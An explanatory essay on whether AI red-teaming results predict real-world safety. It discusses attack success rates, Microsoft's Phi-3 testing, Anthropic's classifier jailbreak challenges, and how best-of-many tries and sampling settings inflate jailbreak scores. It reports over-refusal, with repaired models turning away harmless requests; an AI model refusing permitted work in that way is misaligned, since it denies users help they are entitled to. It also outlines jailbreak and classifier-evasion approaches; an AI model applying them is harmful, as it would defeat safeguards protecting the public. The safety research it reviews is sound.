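# Whether AI red-teaming results translate into real-world safety

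## What red-teaming tests, and what it would mean for the results to carry over

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find harmful or forbidden behaviour, usually before the public gets access to it. The attacker may type requests by hand, run software that generates thousands of them, or hide instructions in a document that the system will read. Companies use the results to check whether their systems meet their published responsible-AI principles on matters such as safety, fairness and privacy. A 2023 US executive order defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in collaboration with the developer.

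*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours in the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began to send "red teams" against classified computer systems. An attack on a computer network usually has a definite aim, such as copying a file, and both sides can agree afterwards whether it worked. With a chatbot, the unwanted result is often a piece of text, and reasonable people may disagree about whether it is harmful.

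### Who attacks, what they attack, and what comes out

Developers' own staff do much of the red-teaming. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Developers also bring in outsiders for knowledge that their staff lack. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions scientists who examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could design biological experiments. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the world, describes public red-teaming, in which members of the public probe a system under controlled or contest conditions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, counts 19 such competitions and 8.5 million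 red-teaming conversations in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Other language models can also act as attackers. Some testers work without the developer's involvement. For *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, auditors at the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested four widely used chatbots and reported the failures they found but not a failure rate.

The choice of attacker affects which harms red-teaming finds. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises and found that crowds working under time limits kept to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. Experts tested in more depth, but in areas that they or the organisers had chosen. When language models did the attacking, the software that scored the replies had been trained on existing collections of offensive text, which covered only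 certain kinds of offence.

Testers may attack a bare model, which takes in text and returns text, or a finished product, which adds filters, stored instructions, search tools and a screen. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack that works on a model may fail against the product built on it, and that a team that tests only the model will miss weaknesses in the rest of the product. In one of their cases, the way in was an outdated video-processing component, not the AI model. In a 2026 study, Huang, Zhang and colleagues examined how five widely used models responded to suicide-related questions, both through the ordinary chat window and through the programming interface that software developers use. They wanted to learn whether any caution came from the model or from safeguards in the product.

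The oldest kind of result is a list of failures. OpenAI, for example, asks its outside testers to record each prompt, the model's response, the type of harm, a risk level and the reason for that level. Much of this information stays private. Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, and the organisers published specific examples from only three of them.

Increasingly, the list comes with an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge marks as having produced the unwanted behaviour. For example, 40 successes in 500 attempts give a rate of 8%. The judge may be a person, a simple search for telltale words, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the standard it stands in for, which is the verdict an expert would reach under the company's policy. The paper also ties the rate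 to a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what means, with what resources and to what end. Without a threat model, a reader cannot tell what the percentage measures. Gray Swan, for example, reports the chance that safeguards break within a single attempt. In November 2026 it put that chance at 1.4% for help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made fifty would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

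### Benchmarks before release, monitoring after it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can run it on several models and compare them. But somebody has to think of a harm before writing questions to test for it. For that reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red-teaming is a different activity, one that takes far more human effort but can find kinds of harm that no benchmark yet covers.

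In practice, red-teaming and repeatable testing overlap. When red-teamers found gaps in the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs and kept the enlarged set as a repeatable test. Gray Swan draws the attacks for its benchmarks from its public competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for an October 2026 update, lists challenging prompts, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training), a mental health benchmark and simulated adversarial users as separate items in its contents. The claim that a model "passed red-teaming" could refer to any of these.

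Monitoring starts when people begin to use the system. It produces a harm rate, which is how often a given unwanted behaviour occurs in a stated body of use, for example per 100,000 messages. Monitoring captures what users actually ask, which red-teamers can only imitate, but any harm it records has already reached somebody. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives this as a reason for using simulated people in its August 2026 study of how chatbots respond to users in a mental health crisis. Simulation also allowed it to test different models with the same user, which does not happen in real use.

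### From a principle to an outcome

A company might publish the rule "our chatbot must never encourage self-harm". For the rule to make a difference, the company has to turn it into a harm category, build a test for that category, and use the results to fix the chatbot. Somebody then decides to release the chatbot, people use it, and their use has consequences. The rule can lose some of its effect at any of these steps.

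The word "encourage" is too loose for a judge to apply, because it is unclear whether it covers a short story about suicide, help with a farewell letter, or a reply that fails to notice a hint. Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 separate behaviours, and describes only half of them as clinically validated, with a well understood effect on people in crisis. In its tests, recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when the details suggested that it might be about the user's own death. If the invented company's category covers only explicit endorsement, its testers will never look at such writing, although many readers of the published rule would assume that they had.

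Next the testers have to decide which users to imitate. Someone trying to trick the chatbot into praising self-harm behaves very differently from a grieving person who drifts towards the subject over a long evening. Microsoft's team has played such distressed users in extended conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it, and they complain that most safety research assumes a hostile user. If the company's testers send 500 single messages, all in English and each using a known trick, they learn nothing about how the chatbot handles long conversations or Spanish. Their automated judge also makes mistakes, and a kind tone may lead it to pass a reply that agrees things are hopeless.

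Suppose 40 of the 500 attempts succeed. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and product teams develop the fixes, so each finding competes with the product team's other work. If the invented company works the same way, its engineers might train the model on those 40 conversations but leave the same fault in place for requests worded differently. The safety training might also go too far and cause over-refusal, where the model turns away harmless requests. Here, that would mean the chatbot shuts down when a bereaved user mentions how a brother died.

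OpenAI made a repair of this kind in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. This is a large change in what the chatbot wrote, judged by OpenAI's own standard, but it doesn't measure how many people came to less harm.

In the invented company's retest, 10 of 500 attempts succeed, or 2%. The company's rule uses the word "never", so it doesn't help the managers decide whether 2% is low enough to launch. If they choose a threshold after seeing the result, they can choose one the system already meets. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to set the threshold of acceptable risk before the exercise begins and to name who is responsible for the repairs. Ahmad and colleagues, writing from inside OpenAI, go further and say that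 red-teaming needs thresholds specified from outside.

After release, the chatbot people use begins to differ from the one the testers attacked. The developer updates the model, rewrites its standing instructions or gives it a memory of earlier conversations. Other firms build the model into their own products, with fewer safeguards or none. More teenagers may use the chatbot than the testers planned for.

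Finally, the harm that the rule exists to prevent happens to a person, outside the transcript. A reply that any judge would condemn may go to a novelist who is unaffected by it, or to someone in danger, who may act on it or may call a friend instead. The company will seldom find out which of these happened. A person can also come to harm after a conversation in which every reply would have passed the test.

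### Four things that "red-teaming works" can mean

The most modest claim is that red-teaming finds real flaws. To establish it, someone has to reproduce the failure in the version people will use, using a method that a real user or attacker might plausibly try. The same prompt can draw a harmful reply once and a harmless one the next time, so Microsoft's testers sent each prompt 50 times when they checked an image generator for gender bias. Still, one well-documented case is enough to show that a flaw exists.

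Someone choosing between two chatbots also needs to know whether red-teaming ranks systems correctly, that is, whether the system that does worse under attack also does worse in use. Showing this would require attacking several systems or versions under the same conditions, judging the results in the same way, and measuring each one's rate of harm in use. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that published attack success rates are often comparable even with one another.

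A stronger claim is that red-teaming predicts harm rates. To check this, the tester has to predict a rate before release, say 5 self-harm failures per 100,000 messages, and compare it with the rate observed afterwards, using the same definition of failure and the same judge both times. A test that predicts these rates accurately has predictive validity. A test could rank ten chatbots correctly and still be wrong about each one's rate by a factor of a hundred.

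The public presumably cares whether red-teaming reduces harm. Testing that causal claim requires comparing real-world outcomes, such as injuries or frauds, with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers could compare similar systems released with more and less testing, or the same system before and after a repair. A correlation between more testing and less harm would not show that testing was the cause, because a careful company may both test more and attract more cautious customers. Red-teaming can reduce harm even if its attack success rates predict nothing, since a team may find one grave flaw and get it fixed.

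### How a high attack success rate and a low harm rate can both be true

An attack success rate divides failures by attacks, while a harm rate divides failures by all the messages people send the system, most of which are about homework, recipes and computer code. Let q be the share of messages that are as hard for the system as the test prompts, f the failure rate on those messages, and g the failure rate on the rest. The harm rate is then q × f + (1 − q) × g. If q and g are both very small, the harm rate is small even when f is high.

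*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, gives figures for an actual model. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe responses to 7.2% of a set of challenging prompts about self-harm. In a large sample of ChatGPT traffic, 5.5 of every 100,000 replies from the same model were unsafe in this way. The test used real prompts that earlier models had failed on, so 7.2% is strictly a failure rate on hard cases and not an attack success rate, but the same arithmetic applies. If all the failures in the ChatGPT traffic came from prompts as hard as those in the test, such prompts would account for about 76 of every 100,000 replies.

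The failure rate on challenging prompts and the failure rate in use can also change independently. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the self-harm prompts rose from 5.1% to 7.2%, while the rate in use barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 turns. For extremism, GPT-5.1 had no failures on the challenging prompts but about 2 per 100,000 turns in use.

The harm rate has its own limitations. Even at 5.5 per 100,000 turns, a service that handled 100 million turns a day would produce 5,500 unsafe replies about self-harm daily. The rate also reveals very little about the risk of one competent person getting help with a weapon, because it averages over everybody's recipes and homework. The attack success rate comes closer to measuring that risk.

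There are four broad positions on how far red-teaming results carry over. Bullwinkel and colleagues are among those who hold that repeated rounds of attack and repair, such as those Microsoft ran on its Phi-3 models, make systems steadily harder to break. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that comparing attack success rates often gives no sound basis for saying one system is safer than another. Majumdar and colleagues hold that red-teamers concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook the harms that emerge when models, users and surroundings interact. Williams and colleagues propose to forecast harm by replaying real past conversations through an unreleased model, and to check the forecast after release.

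## The case that repeated testing and fixing makes released systems safer

Professional AI red-teamers rarely claim that they can prove a system safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues take their argument from computer security, where defenders try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, because nobody expects to build a system that a rich and patient attacker can't break. A theoretical result supports a similar view of language models. If a model has any chance of producing a certain output, then some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Safety training makes that prompt harder to find but can't rule it out.

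On this view, red-teaming is worthwhile if it closes the easy ways in. Attackers then need more time or skill, some of them give up, and the next round starts from a harder target. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare today's prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads) to buffer overflows, a memory bug familiar from early-2000s software. Engineers never eliminated buffer overflows, but layers of defence now largely contain them. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, reasons similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the chance of someone misusing a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them.

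If the argument is right, attacks should become measurably harder after a fix, including attacks the developers haven't seen before. The system should also stay useful, since a chatbot that refused every request would pass any red-teaming exercise.

### Microsoft's Phi-3 cycle

In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3, a series of language models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company prepared them through repeated rounds of a five-stage "break-fix" cycle.

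Staff began each round by assembling training data. They took some of it from public collections, partly with answers rewritten by GPT-4, and wrote the rest to address weaknesses that the red team had reported. They then trained the model on this data, mixed with ordinary examples to preserve its general abilities. They first gave it good answers to imitate, and then pairs of answers in which one was better. Next, they compared many versions of the model on automated benchmarks and picked the most promising as release candidates, which Microsoft's AI Red Team then attacked. Finally, staff combined the benchmark results and the red team's findings into a list of weaknesses, which they used to shape the training data for the next round.

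The red team played two kinds of adversary, each in both single messages and longer conversations. The low-skilled adversary was a typical chatbot user who simply asks for harmful content. The intermediate adversary tried to get around the safety training with basic encodings and publicly available jailbreaks. The red team automated much of the testing, using GPT-4 to play the low-skilled adversary in conversations of five or eight turns, and checked the automated scores by hand.

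Microsoft chose these two because they represent the most common ways users get harmful content out of a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues support the emphasis on simple methods by citing a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector. The attackers relied on easy tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo, not on sophisticated mathematics. The Phi-3 exercise is therefore relevant to everyday misuse, but it involved no expert adversary, so it shows little about what a determined specialist could do.

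The red team worked independently of the people who trained the model. It took its harm categories from Microsoft's internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, and these didn't necessarily match the categories in the training data. This separation matters because a team that both trains and tests a model can easily overlook the same harms in both tasks. But the separation was only partial, because the red team shared its findings with the trainers after every round, and the trainers gradually learned what it looked for.

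Microsoft gave a set of the red team's prompts to the models from before and after several rounds of testing and fixing. Harmful output fell by 75% on average across the harm categories. Haider and colleagues warn that the percentages of harmful responses are inflated because the red team wrote its prompts to provoke harm. This warning applies to the level of harm, which would be lower among ordinary users both before and after the fixes.

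The size of the fall is also uncertain because the red team's findings helped shape the training data, and Haider and colleagues don't mention keeping any red-team prompts from the trainers. The models may have learned to handle those kinds of request better than others. Suppose 40% of the harmful replies in real use came from requests like the red team's, and the fixes had no effect on the rest. A 75% fall on the test prompts would then mean a 30% fall in real use. Microsoft gave no harm rates from real use, and a developer can see little of what happens when a model runs on somebody's phone.

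Another of Microsoft's tests suggests a smaller gain. GPT-4 played an adversary trying to persuade each model to ignore its safety training, and a judge recorded how often the replies contained any harm. The rate was between 10.7% and 12.3% for the three Phi-3 models and 15.0% for their predecessor, Phi-2. This comparison is loose because Phi-2 was a different, smaller model rather than an unrepaired version of Phi-3. Rival models from Google, Meta and Mistral scored between 11.4% and 15.6%, so the Phi-3 models were at the better end of a narrow range.

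In August 2024 the red team tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, with fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, its safety training had been only in English, so the protection had carried over to languages the training didn't cover. But a role-playing strategy that took several turns still produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language.

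### Harmless requests that the repaired models refused

Haider and colleagues also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts that most models should refuse and 250 safe ones that they should answer. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts and 26.4% of the safe ones. Phi-2 had refused only 1.5% and 0.4%, respectively.

XSTest is designed to expose exaggerated caution, so the 26.4% figure, like an attack success rate, does not predict how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But people who send many borderline requests, such as history students, would run into it often.

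Models that refused more unsafe prompts tended to refuse more safe ones too, but how many more varied a great deal. Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, refused 79.0% of the unsafe prompts and 12.4% of the safe ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts (81.5%) but only 2.4% of the safe ones, so some of the over-refusal in the Phi-3 models was avoidable. A fall in harmful output is hard to interpret without the refusal rate for harmless requests, because a developer can always reduce harmful output by making the model refuse more requests of both kinds.

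### Lessons from 100 products, and OpenAI's repairs before release

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from Microsoft's work on more than 100 products, and several concern which flaws are worth finding. They advise testers to start with the damage a system could do in its actual setting and work backwards to the attacks. The same model carries more risk summarising patient records than helping with creative writing. Automation lets a team try far more attacks, but people still have to judge specialised content such as medical advice, where automated judges are less reliable.

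They also found that the larger Phi-3 models could be more open to jailbreaks because they were better at following instructions. A developer can't assume that fixes made for one model will protect a more capable successor.

Some repairs are much more dependable than others. Engineers closed a known hole by updating the outdated video-processing component and cutting it off from the internal network. Retraining a language model only makes a bad reply less likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model which reads untrusted material could produce any output, and therefore to build protection into the rest of the product as well. Because a repair can create new risks, they suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue side by side, may work better than a single round of testing and repair. Their evidence is a set of case studies, without counts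 of flaws before and after repair.

OpenAI offers similar evidence. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside testers of DALL-E found indirect descriptions that got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it released the system. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied, which could unsettle users and help fraudsters. OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and an automated check that detects when the model departs from its preset voices.

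These cases are good evidence for the modest claim that red-teaming finds real flaws in time to fix them. Without the outside testers, OpenAI might have shipped both faults. But Ahmad and colleagues don't report how often either fault occurred before or after the repair, and they caution that later changes to a system can make a red team's findings outdated.

### Constitutional Classifiers: a closed test, a public one and a redesign

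Anthropic has published more before-and-after numbers than Microsoft or OpenAI. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that is separate from the chatbot. It uses two classifiers, which are language models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off partway. The team wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content, which it called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from them.

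The aim was to prevent "universal jailbreaks", single methods that get a model to give detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, so one leaked answer matters far less than a method that works every time.

For the closed test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot.

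Sharma and colleagues then reran a random tenth of the testers' prompts to find out which part of the system had stopped the attacks. The attack success rate was about 16% against a model with no safety training and 14% against the same model with ordinary safety training. Adding a classifier on the requests lowered the rate to 2%, and adding a second one on the answers lowered it to 0.5%. At least on these prompts, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection.

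The team next built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it on 5,681 automated attacks that used techniques absent from the training data. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and under 5% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. This is better evidence than the Phi-3 figure because the team held attacks back from training. The separation wasn't complete, however, because the team set the classifiers' sensitivity using a larger collection that included the held-out attacks.

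In February 2025 Anthropic put a system with these classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to break it. Anthropic's web page on the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

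The public test does not clearly refute the closed one, because the conditions differed. The questions were different, and participants in the public challenge had an automated grader that told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the gap. Still, the closed test had run for two months without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, and new participants under the new conditions found one within a week.

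Anthropic kept attacking the design, found two more classes of weakness and rebuilt it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the old design with three successors. It counts a serious flaw whenever a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
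|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, with separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The direction is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final version had been as easy to break as the old one, testers would have found between three and four serious flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the underlying chatbot between systems and revised the questions and rewards along the way.

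The hours attackers needed measure the effort of an attack more directly, and they don't rise steadily. Four attacks on the old design worked on every question and took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the second system took 100 hours. Serious flaws in the third system took 33 hours on average, and the single flaw in the final version took 30, although exploiting it didn't work on all eight questions.

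Getting past a model's classifiers may also leave an attacker with a much less competent assistant. Cunningham and colleagues tried two known evasion methods on Claude Opus 4 and measured how well it then answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other.

No participant in the bounty programme found a single attack on the third system that worked on every question, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

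Anthropic has since automated much of this work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* compares an automated red-teaming system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. The automated system did better in 23 of 24 tests and found weaknesses within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. Developers can now test and fix their systems much faster. If attackers build similar tools, attacks will also take less work, and a repair that once added 30 hours to an attack may add very little.

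### What the figures from real use cover

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on Claude's real traffic throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which they compared with 0.38% in the earlier paper. Their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the redesign. These rates measure inconvenience to users. They don't report how many of the flagged queries were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through, so the programme has no harm rates to compare before and after the repair.

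A safeguard also works only where the developer switches it on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's biological-weapons classifiers were inactive for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Red-teaming the classifiers themselves would not have revealed this.

Testing and fixing can continue after release, as they did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic launched the model on June 9 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Within three days the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around them, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the method made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. By Anthropic's account, weaker models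 already available could do the same. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and the model returned on July 1.

The change also caused more false alarms during routine coding. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributes to Anthropic both the 99% figure and the report that US government testers had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The percentage covers only one technique and doesn't indicate how well the classifier would do against the next one.

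Anthropic prepares for unknown attacks with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, in the hope that a small breach will reach only those requests and not dangerous ones. At launch, the margin covered almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company says it checked that the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but it published no figure for how many the classifier misses, so readers can't tell whether the change reduced protection.

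People also disagree about what counts as a breach. When an AI researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, its developer told SecurityWeek that the method bypassed only the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could discover them. On this scale, a jailbreak can become less serious as public tools catch up with what it unlocks, a change that counting jailbreaks before and after a repair would not show.

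New models keep arriving while this work goes on. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up.

### How to tell whether a repair holds against new attacks

To check whether a fix works against attacks it wasn't trained on, a red team can divide its successful attacks into two groups before the repair begins and give the trainers only one. If the repaired system resists both groups about equally well, it has learned something more general than how to block the attacks used in training. Each kind of attack should go entirely into one group, because the test would be too easy if both groups contained the same trick in different words.

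Cunningham and colleagues divided their data by person, testing some of their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The best version of one low-compute classifier let through about 1.4% of these attacks. There is also some evidence that developers can train classifiers to generalize in this way. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers lost less accuracy when moved from familiar attacks to unfamiliar ones.

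Old attacks are limited as evidence because nobody designed them to beat the new defence. In a stronger test, the developer would recruit attackers who know about the repair and give them time to adapt to it. It would assign them at random to the old version or the new one, with the same questions, pay, hours and judge, then compare how long each group took to succeed and how many never did. If the median attacker needed 10 hours on the old version and 60 on the new one, that would directly support the practitioners' claim about the effort attacks require. None of the programmes described here kept conditions that constant. The developer would also have to run both versions on a sample of harmless requests, or it might mistake a system that refuses more requests for a safer one.

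For common harms, a company could also test the repair in use by giving the new version to a random half of its users for a month and having the same judge measure the harm rate in both halves. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic report no such comparison for the repairs described here. Harm rates are a poor measure of the risk from weapons, so for that risk developers have to bring in new attackers and measure how much effort they need.

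## The case that red-teaming scores do not measure safety

Hardly anyone disputes that red-teamers find real flaws. Critics question the attack success rate often reported with those flaws and the conclusions people draw from it, such as that one chatbot is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

Critics first objected that the term "red-teaming" was too loose. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues examined six case studies and surveyed 104 research papers, and found little agreement on what an exercise should test, who should carry it out or what the organisers should report. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them. Their criticism applies to red-teaming as public documents describe it, and they allow that companies may do effective work in private.

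Later critics focused on red-teaming scores rather than the term itself. Chouldechova and colleagues all work at Microsoft, whose own red team supplied much of the evidence for repeated testing and fixing. They examine when a difference between two attack success rates is evidence of a difference in safety. They find that researchers often infer a difference in safety without good grounds.

### What an attack success rate estimates

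Their explanation starts with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. These figures describe the people in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is also making a claim about other patients, and assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, rather than side effects or cost. The doctor cares about the survival rate among all such patients, which statisticians call the estimand, and the trial's figures are estimates of it.

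Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help, because the two figures would still estimate different things. A medical journal would reject such a comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies often make comparisons of this kind.

They define a threat model with three parts to specify what an attack success rate estimates. The success criteria, which the judge tries to apply, determine which responses to a given request count as unwanted. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests attackers might make and how common each is. The conditions cover everything else about the attack, including the attackers' resources, their knowledge of the system and whether they can practise on it beforehand. The attack success rate estimates the probability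 that an attack under those conditions, with a goal drawn from that distribution, produces a response that meets the criteria.

Two rates can be meaningfully compared if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity). The definition of an unsafe response also has to be sensible. A tester could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

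Comparing two versions of a system on the same test can be misleading. If a developer trains the new version on the test questions, its score can improve even though the system is no safer in general. Microsoft's before-and-after test of Phi-3 had a milder form of this problem. Results from different tests can also be comparable. A company that checks a Canadian chatbot for toxic speech needs different tests in English and French, but it can compare the results if both tests define toxic speech the same way.

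Two rates that pass both tests can be compared with each other, but neither predicts harm unless the goals and conditions resemble those of real use.

### One try, or the best of fifty

Many published attack success rates measure the percentage of harmful requests for which at least one of many attempts worked. A tester can therefore raise the rate just by making more attempts at each request.

Two testers can correctly report very different success rates for the same chatbot if they make different numbers of attempts per request. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others. A tester who makes one attempt per request will report a rate of about 2%. A tester who makes 50 attempts per request and counts the best result will report about 64%, because the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

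Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the successes are spread across the requests. The table shows three chatbots with the same average success rate per attempt.

| How often each of 100 requests works | Score from one try per request | Score from the best of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request works 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |
| Fifty requests work 4% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 44% |
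| Two requests always work, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

A patient attacker would get much further with the first chatbot than with the last, and the one-try score gives no hint of this.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of attacking Meta's language model Llama 2. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. The other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of odd characters to the request and adjusts that string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG.

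But they gave their own method 392 tries per request and GCG only one. For their own method, they generated eight responses at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to choose, from all 392, the one most likely to count as a success. With 392 tries, even a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. The two figures therefore don't show which method is more effective, just as the mismatched survival rates wouldn't show which treatment is better.

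Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries, generating 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. With one try, the success rate for the model in the original comparison stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. With the best of 49, it rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to work on any one try, but it gave many others a small chance of working where they had none, and a small chance becomes a large one over 49 tries.

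Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its responses very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% against this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, some of the apparent power of elaborate jailbreaks may come from repeated attempts.

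Counting the best of many tries is reasonable. A real attacker can keep regenerating responses, so a score based on 50 tries describes that attacker better than a score based on one. But readers often can't tell which kind of score they have. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. "Top-1" also means different things in different papers. Nobody can correct the figures unless the testers kept a record of every attempt.

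### Test requests that are not harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues also read the 160 requests and found that many were innocuous. One, in the category for adult content, asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Junjie Chu and colleagues had written the requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies forbid. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded with one try and no jailbreak, which would suggest that the models were very unsafe if the requests had all been harmful.

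Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten requests about politics with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as write campaign material for particular groups of voters, without giving it the details it would need. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading because answering an acceptable question does not break the policy.

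The choice of requests also undermines comparisons between kinds of harm. Suppose a chatbot scores 40% on adult content and 10% on hate speech. It may be worse at handling adult content, or the testers may have written easier requests for that category. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in the other. They suggest that one sound way to compare categories is to take the harmful requests in each from what users actually send. OpenAI's forecasting study similarly replays real conversations.

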